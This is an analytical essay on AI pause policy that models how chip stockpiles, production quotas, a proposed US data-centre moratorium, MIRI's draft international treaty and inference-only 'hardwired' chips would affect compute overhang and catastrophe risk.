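State hazard is the monthly danger of operating a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of each unit of capability gained, and speed is the number of units gained per month. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.386, with half coming from state hazard and half from step hazard.

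The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, including during a pause, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper includes a case in which safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to H during the wait, because the first model is fairly safe. By then the laboratory has four times the compute, so faster progress afterwards reduces H by 0.201. The net change of −0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

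By the paper's equations, a laboratory that resumes training after a 12-month pause takes about 11 months to make the progress that would otherwise have taken 18, so it finishes about 5 months late. Spending less time at each level reduces state hazard only if the dangerous levels come late. If state hazard were the same at every level, the pause would add risk because the whole period would last longer.

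Fourfold growth in a year is faster than in any row of the first table. If the laboratory's compute grew only 1.9-fold during the pause and at the paper's rate afterwards, the same equations give a saving of about 0.09, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 1.7 points. With 2.5-fold growth, it falls by about 2.8 points. In this model, a larger stockpile makes an early pause safer, contrary to the overhang argument.

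That result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed, which is disputed by people who worry about overhang. If it is proportional, doubling the speed doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total hazard stays the same.

The paper's numbers imply that the stockpile from the 12-month pause would do harm if step hazard rose with speed to a power above about 1.6. If step hazard rose with the square of speed, for example, the fast catch-up after the pause would add about 0.29 to H, more than the 0.173 saved, and the probability of catastrophe would rise by almost 3 points. No one has measured this exponent, and a modest change in it could make the stockpile harmful rather than helpful.

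Productive safety research would matter far more than either effect. In the paper's example, the laboratory moves its research compute to safety during a 12-month pause, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The laboratory then returns to its original pace instead of racing to catch up. Because its fleet has grown fourfold over the year, it can repeat the original path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for customers or further safety work. With a stock ratio of 1.9, it would need about 26%. Whether a stockpile produces a jump therefore depends partly on the rules that apply after the pause.

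*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* presents a simpler model, in which hardware is one of several overhangs, along with unspent investment and unused gains in software efficiency. It estimates the maximum speed of a takeoff from the size of each overhang and how fast developers could use it up. It also accounts for running a model taking much less compute than training it. If a resumed training run produced an AI that could do research, its developer could therefore run many copies at once on existing chips. The months of progress in the tables above do not include this effect, which would grow with the number of chips available for inference.

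In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when a pause would do people alive today more good than harm. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have about 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, but with it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens expected life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%.

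Delay can still be worthwhile if safety research reduces x faster than people die while they wait. Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress before researchers have an AGI system to study. Once they have one, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower gains after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause of one to three years before AGI would fall in the period when he expects waiting to improve safety less. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

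Bostrom's timing calculations weigh deaths during the delay against safety progress. They leave out the chip stock and count only the interests of existing people. He notes that his earlier work, which gave weight to future generations, could justify even very long delays if they reduced the risk of extinction.

The two papers disagree about when to pause mainly because they make different assumptions about safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that the best time for a 12-month pause is the start of the takeoff period if research is equally productive throughout and its results remain useful for later models. If productivity instead triples over the period and half of the knowledge loses its value along the way, the best time to start is month 9.2. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

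## A pause with a production quota or a ban on new data centres

The world's stock of AI chips could grow about fifteenfold during a three-year pause if production is unrestricted. Governments could reduce that growth by capping chip production. The table compares three annual quotas with output that grows 2.5-fold a year, starting from the baseline of 20 million H100e in stock and 18 million a year in output. Stock ratios are in brackets.

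| Production allowed | Stock after one year (million H100e) | Stock after two years (million H100e) | Stock after three years (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 49 (2.5) | 123 (6.2) | 307 (15) |
| Baseline output | 38 (1.9) | 56 (2.8) | 74 (3.7) |
| Half of baseline output | 29 (1.45) | 38 (1.9) | 47 (2.35) |
| None | 20 (1.0) | 20 (1.0) | 20 (1.0) |

Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so orders of magnitude are the best measure of a quota's effect. Over three years, the stock grows by 1.19 orders of magnitude with unlimited production and by 0.57 under the baseline quota, so the quota removes 52% of the increase. The next table repeats this calculation for each quota and for two rates of unrestricted growth.

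| Quota | Growth in output without a quota | Removed after one year | Removed after two years | Removed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline output | 2.5-fold a year | 29% | 43% | 52% |
| Half of baseline output | 2.5-fold a year | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| Baseline output | 3.3-fold a year | 36% | 52% | 60% |
| Half of baseline output | 3.3-fold a year | 63% | 70% | 74% |

The 3.3-fold rate includes the surge of 2023, so the upper two rows are the better guide. If output would have grown only 1.7-fold a year without a quota, the baseline quota would remove 18%, 28% and 36%.

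A quota matters more in a long pause because unrestricted output compounds. Without a quota, the stock grows about 2.5-fold each year of the pause. Under the baseline quota, factories add 18 million H100e each year, so the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. The quota reduces the jump after a one-year pause from 3.3 to 2.4 months of frontier progress, and the jump after a three-year pause from 10.0 to 4.8 months.

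Over three years, preventing output from growing removes about five months of the jump. Halving output removes less than two more months, and stopping production removes the last three. The baseline quota would also be the easiest for chipmakers to accept, since they could keep selling as much computing power as before.

A quota's base year can matter as much as its percentage. By the end of 2026, the stock will probably be about 50 million H100e and output 45 million a year. A law that then limited production to 18 million a year, the rate in late 2025, would cut output by 60%. After three years, the stock would be 2.1 times its size at the end of 2026, compared with 3.7 times if the law froze output at 45 million a year.

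Retiring chips also makes a bigger proportional difference under a tight quota. If owners scrapped every chip sold before 2025 within three years, the ratio would fall from 2.35 to 2.0 under the half quota and from 1.0 to 0.67 under a complete halt. But owners would probably keep old chips running longer if they couldn't replace them.

A quota would also slow progress after the first resumed training run. Without one, after three years of 2.5-fold annual growth, factories would be making 281 million H100e a year when training resumed. Under the baseline quota they would be making 18 million, and chipmakers would have had little reason to build the factories needed to make more.

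### The unit of the quota

A law could limit the number of chips made each year, which is simpler to count than H100e, but the computing power added each year would still grow as chips improved. Suppose baseline output is 18 million H100e a year, all of it from Nvidia Blackwells worth 2.53 H100e each. The law would then fix production at 7.1 million chips a year. If the factories switched after the first year to Rubin, which performs 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations, the same number of chips would supply 63 million H100e a year.

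Over three years the factories add 144 million H100e, which gives a stock ratio of 8.2 and a jump of 7.7 months. This jump is slightly larger than the 7.5 months expected without a quota if output grew 1.7-fold a year.

Earlier generations of chips also brought large gains. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts one H100 as equivalent to 3.2 A100s. Over the three steps from the A100 to Rubin, the computing power of a fixed number of chips would have grown 28-fold. Companies could also dispute what counts as one chip, since a Blackwell contains two large pieces of silicon in a single package.

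Limits on spending, silicon or electricity have the same weakness to a smaller degree. Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. Dean forecasts that performance per area of silicon will improve by 35% a year. Epoch AI also expects the largest developers to get about four times the computing power from a 2.5- to 3-fold increase in electrical capacity, which means performance per watt would improve by 33% to 60% a year.

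| What the law holds constant each year | Growth in H100e still allowed | Stock ratio after three years | Jump (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e produced | None | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Spending on chips | 1.3-fold a year | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Area of silicon | 1.35-fold a year | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Power needed by new chips | 1.33- to 1.6-fold a year | 5.3–6.9 | 6.1–7.1 |
| Number of chips | 3.5-fold after one year | 8.2 | 7.7 |

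A limit on silicon may be the most practical of these. Inspectors could count the wafers entering a factory without testing the finished chips, and the law could lower the limit each year to offset better designs. A quota in H100e controls computing power more directly, but the unit counts only 8-bit speed. Designers could respond by adding memory, faster connections or 4-bit speed, as Nvidia already did for commercial reasons with the GB300.

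### A complete halt to production

In February 2026 advocates of a hardware moratorium proposed stopping all production and sale of new AI accelerators for data centres that train models. Governments would enforce the halt through agreements with chip factories and export controls on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon.

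The advocates argue mainly that factories are easier to control than software. Data and training methods spread freely, and a company can hide a data centre more easily than a factory that costs over $20 billion and takes years to build. The advocates also argue that safety work at the leading laboratories gains little time, because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, match the leaders' capabilities within about three to fifteen months, depending on the measure. They accept that a halt would cost trillions of dollars and affect medicine and climate research, but existing chips would keep running.

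One objection to a production halt is that the existing chips may already be enough to train a dangerous system. At the conversion rate used earlier, expanding the example run from 250,000 H100e to the whole baseline stock would give about as much gain as 16 months of frontier progress. A run on OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would have given about seven months' worth. A production halt would still allow runs of either size.

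The halt would not stop methods from improving either. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is that methods improve 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, three years of improvements would make each chip as useful as 43 were before. That exceeds the 15-fold growth in the chip stock that the halt would prevent, though the improvements would probably slow without new chips for experiments. One participant in an online debate in early 2026 guessed that ending all processor production worldwide would make the time until superhuman AI only 1.3 to 3 times as long, but gave no calculation.

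The advocates concede that a halt would not prevent training on existing clusters, and claim only that it would prevent the next generation of larger runs. They also answer the overhang argument by proposing to lift the halt in small steps. This would work for hardware, because governments could raise a quota gradually from zero. It would not help with methods discovered during an accompanying training pause, which developers could apply to existing chips as soon as training resumed, so governments would have to lift the limits on training gradually as well.

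The advocates also dismiss small-scale cheating, arguing that frontier training takes more than 50,000 chips, but smuggling has already exceeded that scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Those chips are spread among many buyers, but together they have more than twice the computing power of the example training run. This evidence supports controlling chip production rather than sales, since smugglers can only divert chips that someone has made.

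### Trading chips against models

A proposal from September 2026 would limit chips and models together. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted model to a dangerous one. Under the proposal, a model is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack.

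Under the proposal, the breakout time would be at least two to three years. Because estimates of AI progress are much less certain than estimates of uranium enrichment, this margin is meant to ensure that governments have at least a year to react. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips per owner or permitting only weaker models. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits GPT-6 and a given number of chips may be as safe as one that permits an earlier model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and twice as many chips.

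Gan's assumption that four times the research compute doubles the pace of progress makes it possible to work out this trade:

**breakout time = time needed with today's chips ÷ √(chips allowed ÷ today's chips)**

Suppose a leading developer would need 18 months to build a dangerous model with its present chips. Limiting it to a quarter of those chips would raise this breakout time to 36 months. If regulators allowed half the chips instead, they could keep the breakout time at 36 months only by permitting a weaker model, from which the developer would need about 25 months with all its present chips. Allowing twice as many chips would therefore require a capability limit about seven months of progress lower, measured at the pace of the present chips.

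By the same formula, if the developer's fleet grew as fast as the world's stock during a three-year pause, the breakout time of 18 months would shrink to about 12 under the half quota, 9 under the baseline quota and less than 5 with unrestricted production. Better methods would shorten it further, so the proposal lets regulators tighten the limits during the pause. For instance, if someone published a method that made every chip 20% more productive, regulators could reduce the chip limit by a sixth or withdraw the most capable permitted model.

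The proposal suggests withdrawing at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models, which means destroying their weights. Nobody can withdraw open-weight models, which the proposal places six to eight months behind the leaders, so a team could still start from a model at least that capable. Regulators would also need to know who holds the existing chips. A production quota alone does not limit how many chips one owner may collect, and even with a limit per owner, several owners could pool their chips.

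### The US bill against new data centres

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would limit the installation of chips in the United States but not their production. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the bill on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced the House version on 24 June.

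The bill covers any site that developers use to build or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling for individual components or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. Adjacent sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the bill by dividing a large data centre into small adjacent ones.

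From the day of enactment, no one could begin or continue building such a site or upgrading existing sites. The ban would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the economic gains with workers and protected communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage, among other conditions. The bill sets no end date, because one of those laws would have to end the ban explicitly.

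The Commerce Department would also have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for other large-scale training or use of AI models, to any country without comparable laws. The prohibition would cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

The bill would not stop anyone from training models on existing chips, although its findings quote the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) describes a separate bill that would restrict training, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The act would prohibit further training or modification of any system that took 10^25 or more operations to train, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The example run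 of 1.3 × 10^27 operations is 130 times that threshold. If Congress passed both bills, the United States would have a training pause and a ban on new data centres at the same time.

Neither chamber has voted on the data-centre bill. LegiScan lists only committee referrals, on 25 March in the Senate and 24 June in the House. When Sanders introduced the bill, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Support has since grown. In June, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on one of the House committees considering the bill, backed a national moratorium (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026). By November, the House version had 20 Democratic co-sponsors.

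Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and on 17 November a group of current and incoming representatives urged Congress to pass the bill, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) cites a poll in which 66% of Americans opposed building more data centres. But Democrats will hold only 56 of the 100 Senate seats, too few to overcome a filibuster or a veto by President Trump, whose administration promotes data-centre construction.

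### Where the chips could go

Even without a ban, about 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running at that point, if installation takes three months. This estimate is based on typical installation times, not a count of chips waiting for electricity. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install its hardware, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia may also record a sale while the chips are still with a server manufacturer. This suggests that most of the 4 million were being delivered or installed, although some owners may have lacked power for theirs.

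Power would be a tighter limit on moving chips abroad. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's reported power capacity with estimates of its computing power. The company had 0.6 gigawatts for 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million a year later. By then the whole fleet needed about 1.1 gigawatts per million H100e, and the chips added in 2025 needed slightly less than 1 gigawatt per million. At that rate, the bill's threshold of 20 megawatts is enough for roughly 20,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the fleet in the example run.

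The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a lower figure, just over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e, or about 0.7 gigawatts per million. That figure comes from Epoch AI's database and covers only the rated power of the chips. Complete data centres typically draw about twice as much, which would be 1.3 gigawatts per million.

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. At baseline output, a US ban would leave 13 million H100e a year without their usual destination. To run them, other countries would need to add roughly 13 gigawatts of data-centre capacity each year, on top of the 5 gigawatts they already need for their own share. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, an opinion article against the bill, Lacalle (2026) expects China's total data-centre capacity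 to grow by 8 gigawatts in 2026. He says a 100-megawatt site takes under 12 months to build in China, around 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

The next table shows how many chips would be running if chipmakers kept delivering 18 million H100e a year. It starts from 16 million running and assumes installation always takes three months. In the last row, no other country has comparable laws, so only Huawei's chips reach new data centres. Ratios to the starting number are in brackets.

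| Policy | Running after one year (million H100e) | Running after three years (million H100e) | Delivered but not running after three years (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data-centre ban | 34 (2.1) | 70 (4.4) | 4 |
| US ban, other countries keep their 28% share | 21 (1.3) | 31 (1.9) | 43 |
| US ban and fully effective export ban | 17 (1.03) | 18 (1.1) | 56 |

A US ban could therefore keep the jump small even if chip production never slowed down, because developers can't train on chips in a warehouse. When the ban ended, the stored chips would need buildings and power before anyone could use them. Running 43 million H100e would take about 43 gigawatts, and OpenAI added only 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. The ban would delay much of the jump and spread it over several years.

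Buyers would probably not store that many chips. The 13 million H100e displaced each year would cost about $90 billion even at the lowest price assumed for Rubin, and they would become outdated in storage. Buyers who expected a short ban might accept this, but most would cancel their orders if they expected it to last for years. Chipmakers would then cut production, and the ban would work much like a quota. If output fell to the 28% that other countries buy, the total stock would grow 1.8-fold in three years, less than under the half quota.

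The rule against upgrades would also stop owners from adding computing power to existing buildings by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, which they could otherwise do without using more electricity. At the annual efficiency gains of 1.33- to 1.6-fold given above, a site that replaced all its chips after three years would have 2.4 to 4.1 times its original computing power. The bill does not define upgrading, so the rule's effect would depend partly on whether regulators treated replacing a failed chip with a newer model as a repair.

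Texas is already restricting construction by other means. Lacalle reports that Governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more in August 2026 and environmental permits in September. According to Heffernan, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Texas to have nearly 30% of the US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Developers can move projects to other states during such a pause, though changing sites may delay them by years.

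Critics of a national moratorium say it would hand the lead in AI to China. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag". Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls it unilateral disarmament. Lacalle argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has.

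How quickly China could catch up depends mostly on the export ban. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share, the United States had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 and China had about 2 million. If China received none of the displaced chips and its factories doubled their annual output each year from about 0.5 million H100e, it would need around four years to match the US stock. This may overstate Chinese growth, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. If all the displaced chips went to China and it could power them, it would overtake the United States in about a year.

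## MIRI's draft treaty: chips still made, but monitored

When one country bans new data centres, its chips can go elsewhere. A treaty among the main AI powers could prevent that. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Factories would keep making AI chips during the halt, but inspectors would track each chip until it reached a monitored data centre.

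MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft treaty as one example of such an agreement. Scher and colleagues call the draft's numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Limits on training and on existing chips

The draft limits the number of operations in a training run and the number of chips that anyone may connect without supervision.

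| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty | 10^23 operations | Ban |
| Any other training | 10^22 operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Owning a set of chips | 16 H100e | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The example run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations is 1,300 times the limit for a new model. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods will produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

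The 16 H100e line follows from the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an owner below the line could train small models, but a prohibited run would be impractical. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that an earlier version of the treaty set the line at 8 H100e.

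Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than most hobbyists can afford. But two of Nvidia's Rubin chips are enough to cross the line, and they would cost $120,000 to $180,000 if the price assumed earlier is right. Better training methods would also let people build more capable models without crossing the line. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, regulators would have to lower the line below a single H100 within three years to keep preventing models of the same capability. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods.

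Members would have 120 days to find all clusters above the threshold and put them in declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. An appendix sets a slower timetable. Clusters above 10,000 H100e would be under monitoring on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest could take up to two years. The delay would affect only a small part of the stock, because a few large facilities hold most of the chips.

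Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so one option is to link the chips with slow network cables.

### Rules for new chips

Inspectors would monitor new chips from the manufacture of their logic dies and high-bandwidth memory through packaging, sale and installation. Scher speculates that about three factories make all the logic dies, which would make the chips fairly easy to track. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

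Sales of AI chips within and between member states would have a presumption of approval. Each sale of chipmaking equipment, even within a single member state, would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Sales of chips or equipment to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many. They worry especially that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. If a country buys 1 million H100e of chips that last five years, it has none left after five years. If it instead buys equipment that makes 1 million H100e of these chips a year, it has 5 million after five years and can keep that number for as long as the factory runs.

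The researchers prefer to let AI chip production continue because of the benefits of using the chips. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. The Executive Council could cap annual production at a level that allowed for replacements and "modest expansion", but the draft does not require a cap or suggest a number.

The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a production cap or a sale of new equipment. If they disagreed about both, production would be uncapped, but factories could not buy equipment to expand. Output might then stay roughly constant, since AI chip designers already use most of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory.

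### The stock after five and ten years

If output stays at the baseline of 18 million H100e a year and owners retire no chips, the stock grows from 20 million H100e to 110 million after five years and 200 million after ten. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years. The table assumes that all chips last equally long and shows stock ratios in brackets.

| Chip lifetime | Stock after five years (million H100e) | Stock after ten years (million H100e) | Jump after ten years (months) |
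|---|---|---|---|
| No retirement | 110 (5.5) | 200 (10) | 8.4 |
| Six years | 103 (5.2) | 108 (5.4) | 6.2 |
| Five years | 90 (4.5) | 90 (4.5) | 5.5 |
| Three years | 54 (2.7) | 54 (2.7) | 3.6 |

With retirement, the stock stops growing once every chip from before the treaty has gone. From then on, owners retire as many chips each year as factories deliver, and the stock stays at this level:

**steady-state stock = annual output × chip lifetime**

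At the baseline output of 18 million H100e a year and a five-year chip lifetime, the stock would level off at 18 × 5 = 90 million H100e. It would still be 90 million after a 30-year treaty, compared with 560 million if owners never retired a chip. If chips failed at random ages with an average life of five years, the stock would approach 90 million more slowly, reaching 64 million after five years and 81 million after ten.

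If chips last five years and output stays at the level projected for the end of 2026, the stock would level off at 225 million, again 4.5 times the stock projected for that date.

The treaty might lengthen chip lifetimes because it would ban research into faster or more efficient chips, leaving owners with less reason to replace chips that still worked. Broken and surplus chips would also count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might repair them. The row without retirement therefore gives a reasonable upper limit if owners keep old chips in storage under the treaty.

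### When a short chip life limits the stock

A short lifetime puts a ceiling on the stock only if output stops growing. If output grows by a factor of g each year and chips last L years, the stock after the first L years is:

**stock = current annual output × (1 − g^−L) / ln g**

The stock then grows as fast as output does, however long chips last. The next table assumes that output grows by a factor of 1.25 a year, which is Dean's forecast for growth in the silicon processed after 2027. It leaves out the additional growth he forecasts from better designs, since the treaty would ban work on them.

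| Chip lifetime | Stock after five years (million H100e) | Stock after ten years (million H100e) | Jump after ten years (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retirement | 186 (9.3) | 691 (35) | 13.0 |
| Five years | 166 (8.3) | 505 (25) | 11.8 |
| Three years | 120 (6.0) | 367 (18) | 10.7 |

If chips last five years and output stays constant, the stock after ten years is 55% smaller than it would be if chips lasted indefinitely. If output grows by a quarter each year, the stock is 27% smaller, and it is more than five times as large as under constant output. The short life of chips is a good reason to worry more about equipment than about individual chip sales, but it does not make unlimited production safe. The rule on equipment would do more to contain the stockpile if the council used it to stop factories from expanding.

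Even under that rule, factories could switch from Blackwell to Rubin, because the treaty would ban work on new chip designs but not the manufacture of existing ones. If they made the same number of chips, output would rise to 63 million H100e a year, as it would under a quota that counts chips. With a five-year chip lifetime, the stock would then level off at 315 million H100e instead of 90 million. A production cap in H100e would prevent this increase, but the council would have to agree to it.

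### If the treaty ended or a large member withdrew

Suppose the treaty collapsed after ten years of constant output, with chips lasting five years. A developer that used 1.25% of the stock, as in the example run, would have about 1.1 million H100e instead of 250,000. In 150 days it could perform 5.9 × 10^27 operations, nearly 6,000 times the treaty's limit of 10^24 for a new model. Even 100,000 H100e could reach that limit in less than three hours.

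If one country withdrew, the stock available to it would depend on where the chips were. The table assumes that the United States keeps its 72% share of AI compute and that China keeps its share, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10%.

| | End of 2025 (million H100e) | After ten years, five-year chip life (million H100e) | After ten years, no retirement (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 65 | 144 |
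| China | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| World | 20 | 90 | 200 |

A tenth of China's 9 million H100e could repeat the example run in about six weeks. China's share could rise, because chip sales between treaty members would be approved by default, including sales from American companies to Chinese ones. If China received 30% of new chips, it would have 27 million H100e after ten years, more than the world had at the end of 2025.

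A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it complied, it would have almost no usable AI chips left. But a state that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

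The treaty would also let members respond with sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Keeping chips in known locations would make such action easier. Acting against the United States or China would still be very dangerous, and either could use its council seat to veto a surprise inspection of its own sites. The researchers mention stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These would reduce the usable stock even if a departing state refused to surrender its chips.

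If the ban on AI research failed, better methods could matter more than the stockpile, as with a production halt. If methods improved threefold each year for five years, each chip would become 243 times as useful, while the stock would grow only 4.5-fold. Inspectors can count chips, but Scher considers the research ban hard to verify and one of the plan's weak points.

### What continued production would provide

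Continued production would supply many more chips for permitted uses, such as running existing chatbots or developing medical software. If chips last five years, the world would have 90 million H100e after five years of baseline output. If the treaty banned production instead, about 13 million would remain after four years and almost none after five, unless owners kept their chips running longer. A long production ban would therefore gradually end the use of existing models too.

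The council could choose a level in between. The following figures are for chips that last five years.

| Annual output (million H100e) | Steady-state stock (million H100e) | Stock ratio | Jump (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (baseline) | 90 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 45 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Making four million H100e a year, less than a quarter of baseline output, would eventually be enough to replace old chips and hold the stock at 20 million. A cap that allowed only replacement and modest expansion would therefore require a large cut in production. If output were halved instead, the world would still have more than twice as many chips for permitted uses as at the end of 2025, and the jump would be about two and a half months smaller than at full baseline output. Customers might not need the other half of that output if demand weakened during a long pause.

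The larger stock would do the most harm if the treaty collapsed. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a long record of making AI systems safe and a cautious, globally monitored development project, which could bring the stockpile into use gradually. After a collapse, rival states could start training at once on whatever chips they controlled. If the existing chips had been destroyed and the supply chain dismantled, a country might have to spend a decade or more rebuilding before it could attempt superintelligence. The researchers do not think that delay is clearly worth losing all AI chips, because they believe governments can monitor the chips and would enforce the rules.

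## The hardwired pause: only inference chips are made

MIRI's draft treaty would let factories keep making chips that can train frontier models, so inspectors would have to watch those chips for as long as the treaty lasted. In a working paper of October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada propose that factories stop making those chips and instead make inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but cannot practically train a new one. The researchers, who include the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all of the University of California, Berkeley, call this a "hardwired" pause and think it could last ten years or more.

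Holliday told Nautilus that the plan assumes the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. Governments would first register existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was training on them. Once factories were making enough inference-only chips, owners would phase out the old ones. The three Berkeley researchers add in their Mint article that internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training-capable chips for declared research.

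### How an inference-only chip would differ

A chip runs a model by passing data through the model's weights in one direction. Training adds a second pass in the opposite direction to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The chip must store intermediate results for that pass, overwrite the weights and exchange the adjustments with thousands of other chips. A designer could make any of these steps slow or impossible. Holliday describes the proposed chips as restricting the operations used in training and specialising in those used in inference.

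Not all existing inference chips meet that standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as candidates, but warns that owners could probably repurpose some current designs for training easily. It cites a 2023 blog post that describes using Inferentia for training. Other designs may already be poor enough at training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. Future chips would have to be designed to be bad at training, and well-funded groups would try to get round the restriction.

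A stricter design would run only approved models. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, with each block able to stop the chip from working without a valid licence. A later version could tie licences to particular weights, or require several governments to approve each licence. The chip could still hold different models over its life, but its owner would have to defeat the security blocks to load an unapproved one.

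The strictest design builds one approved model into the chip's circuits. The start-up Taalas has made such a chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims the chip runs at up to 17,000 tokens a second, according to a report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). The chip designer AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. A model with a trillion weights would be 125 times as large and would have to be spread over many such chips.

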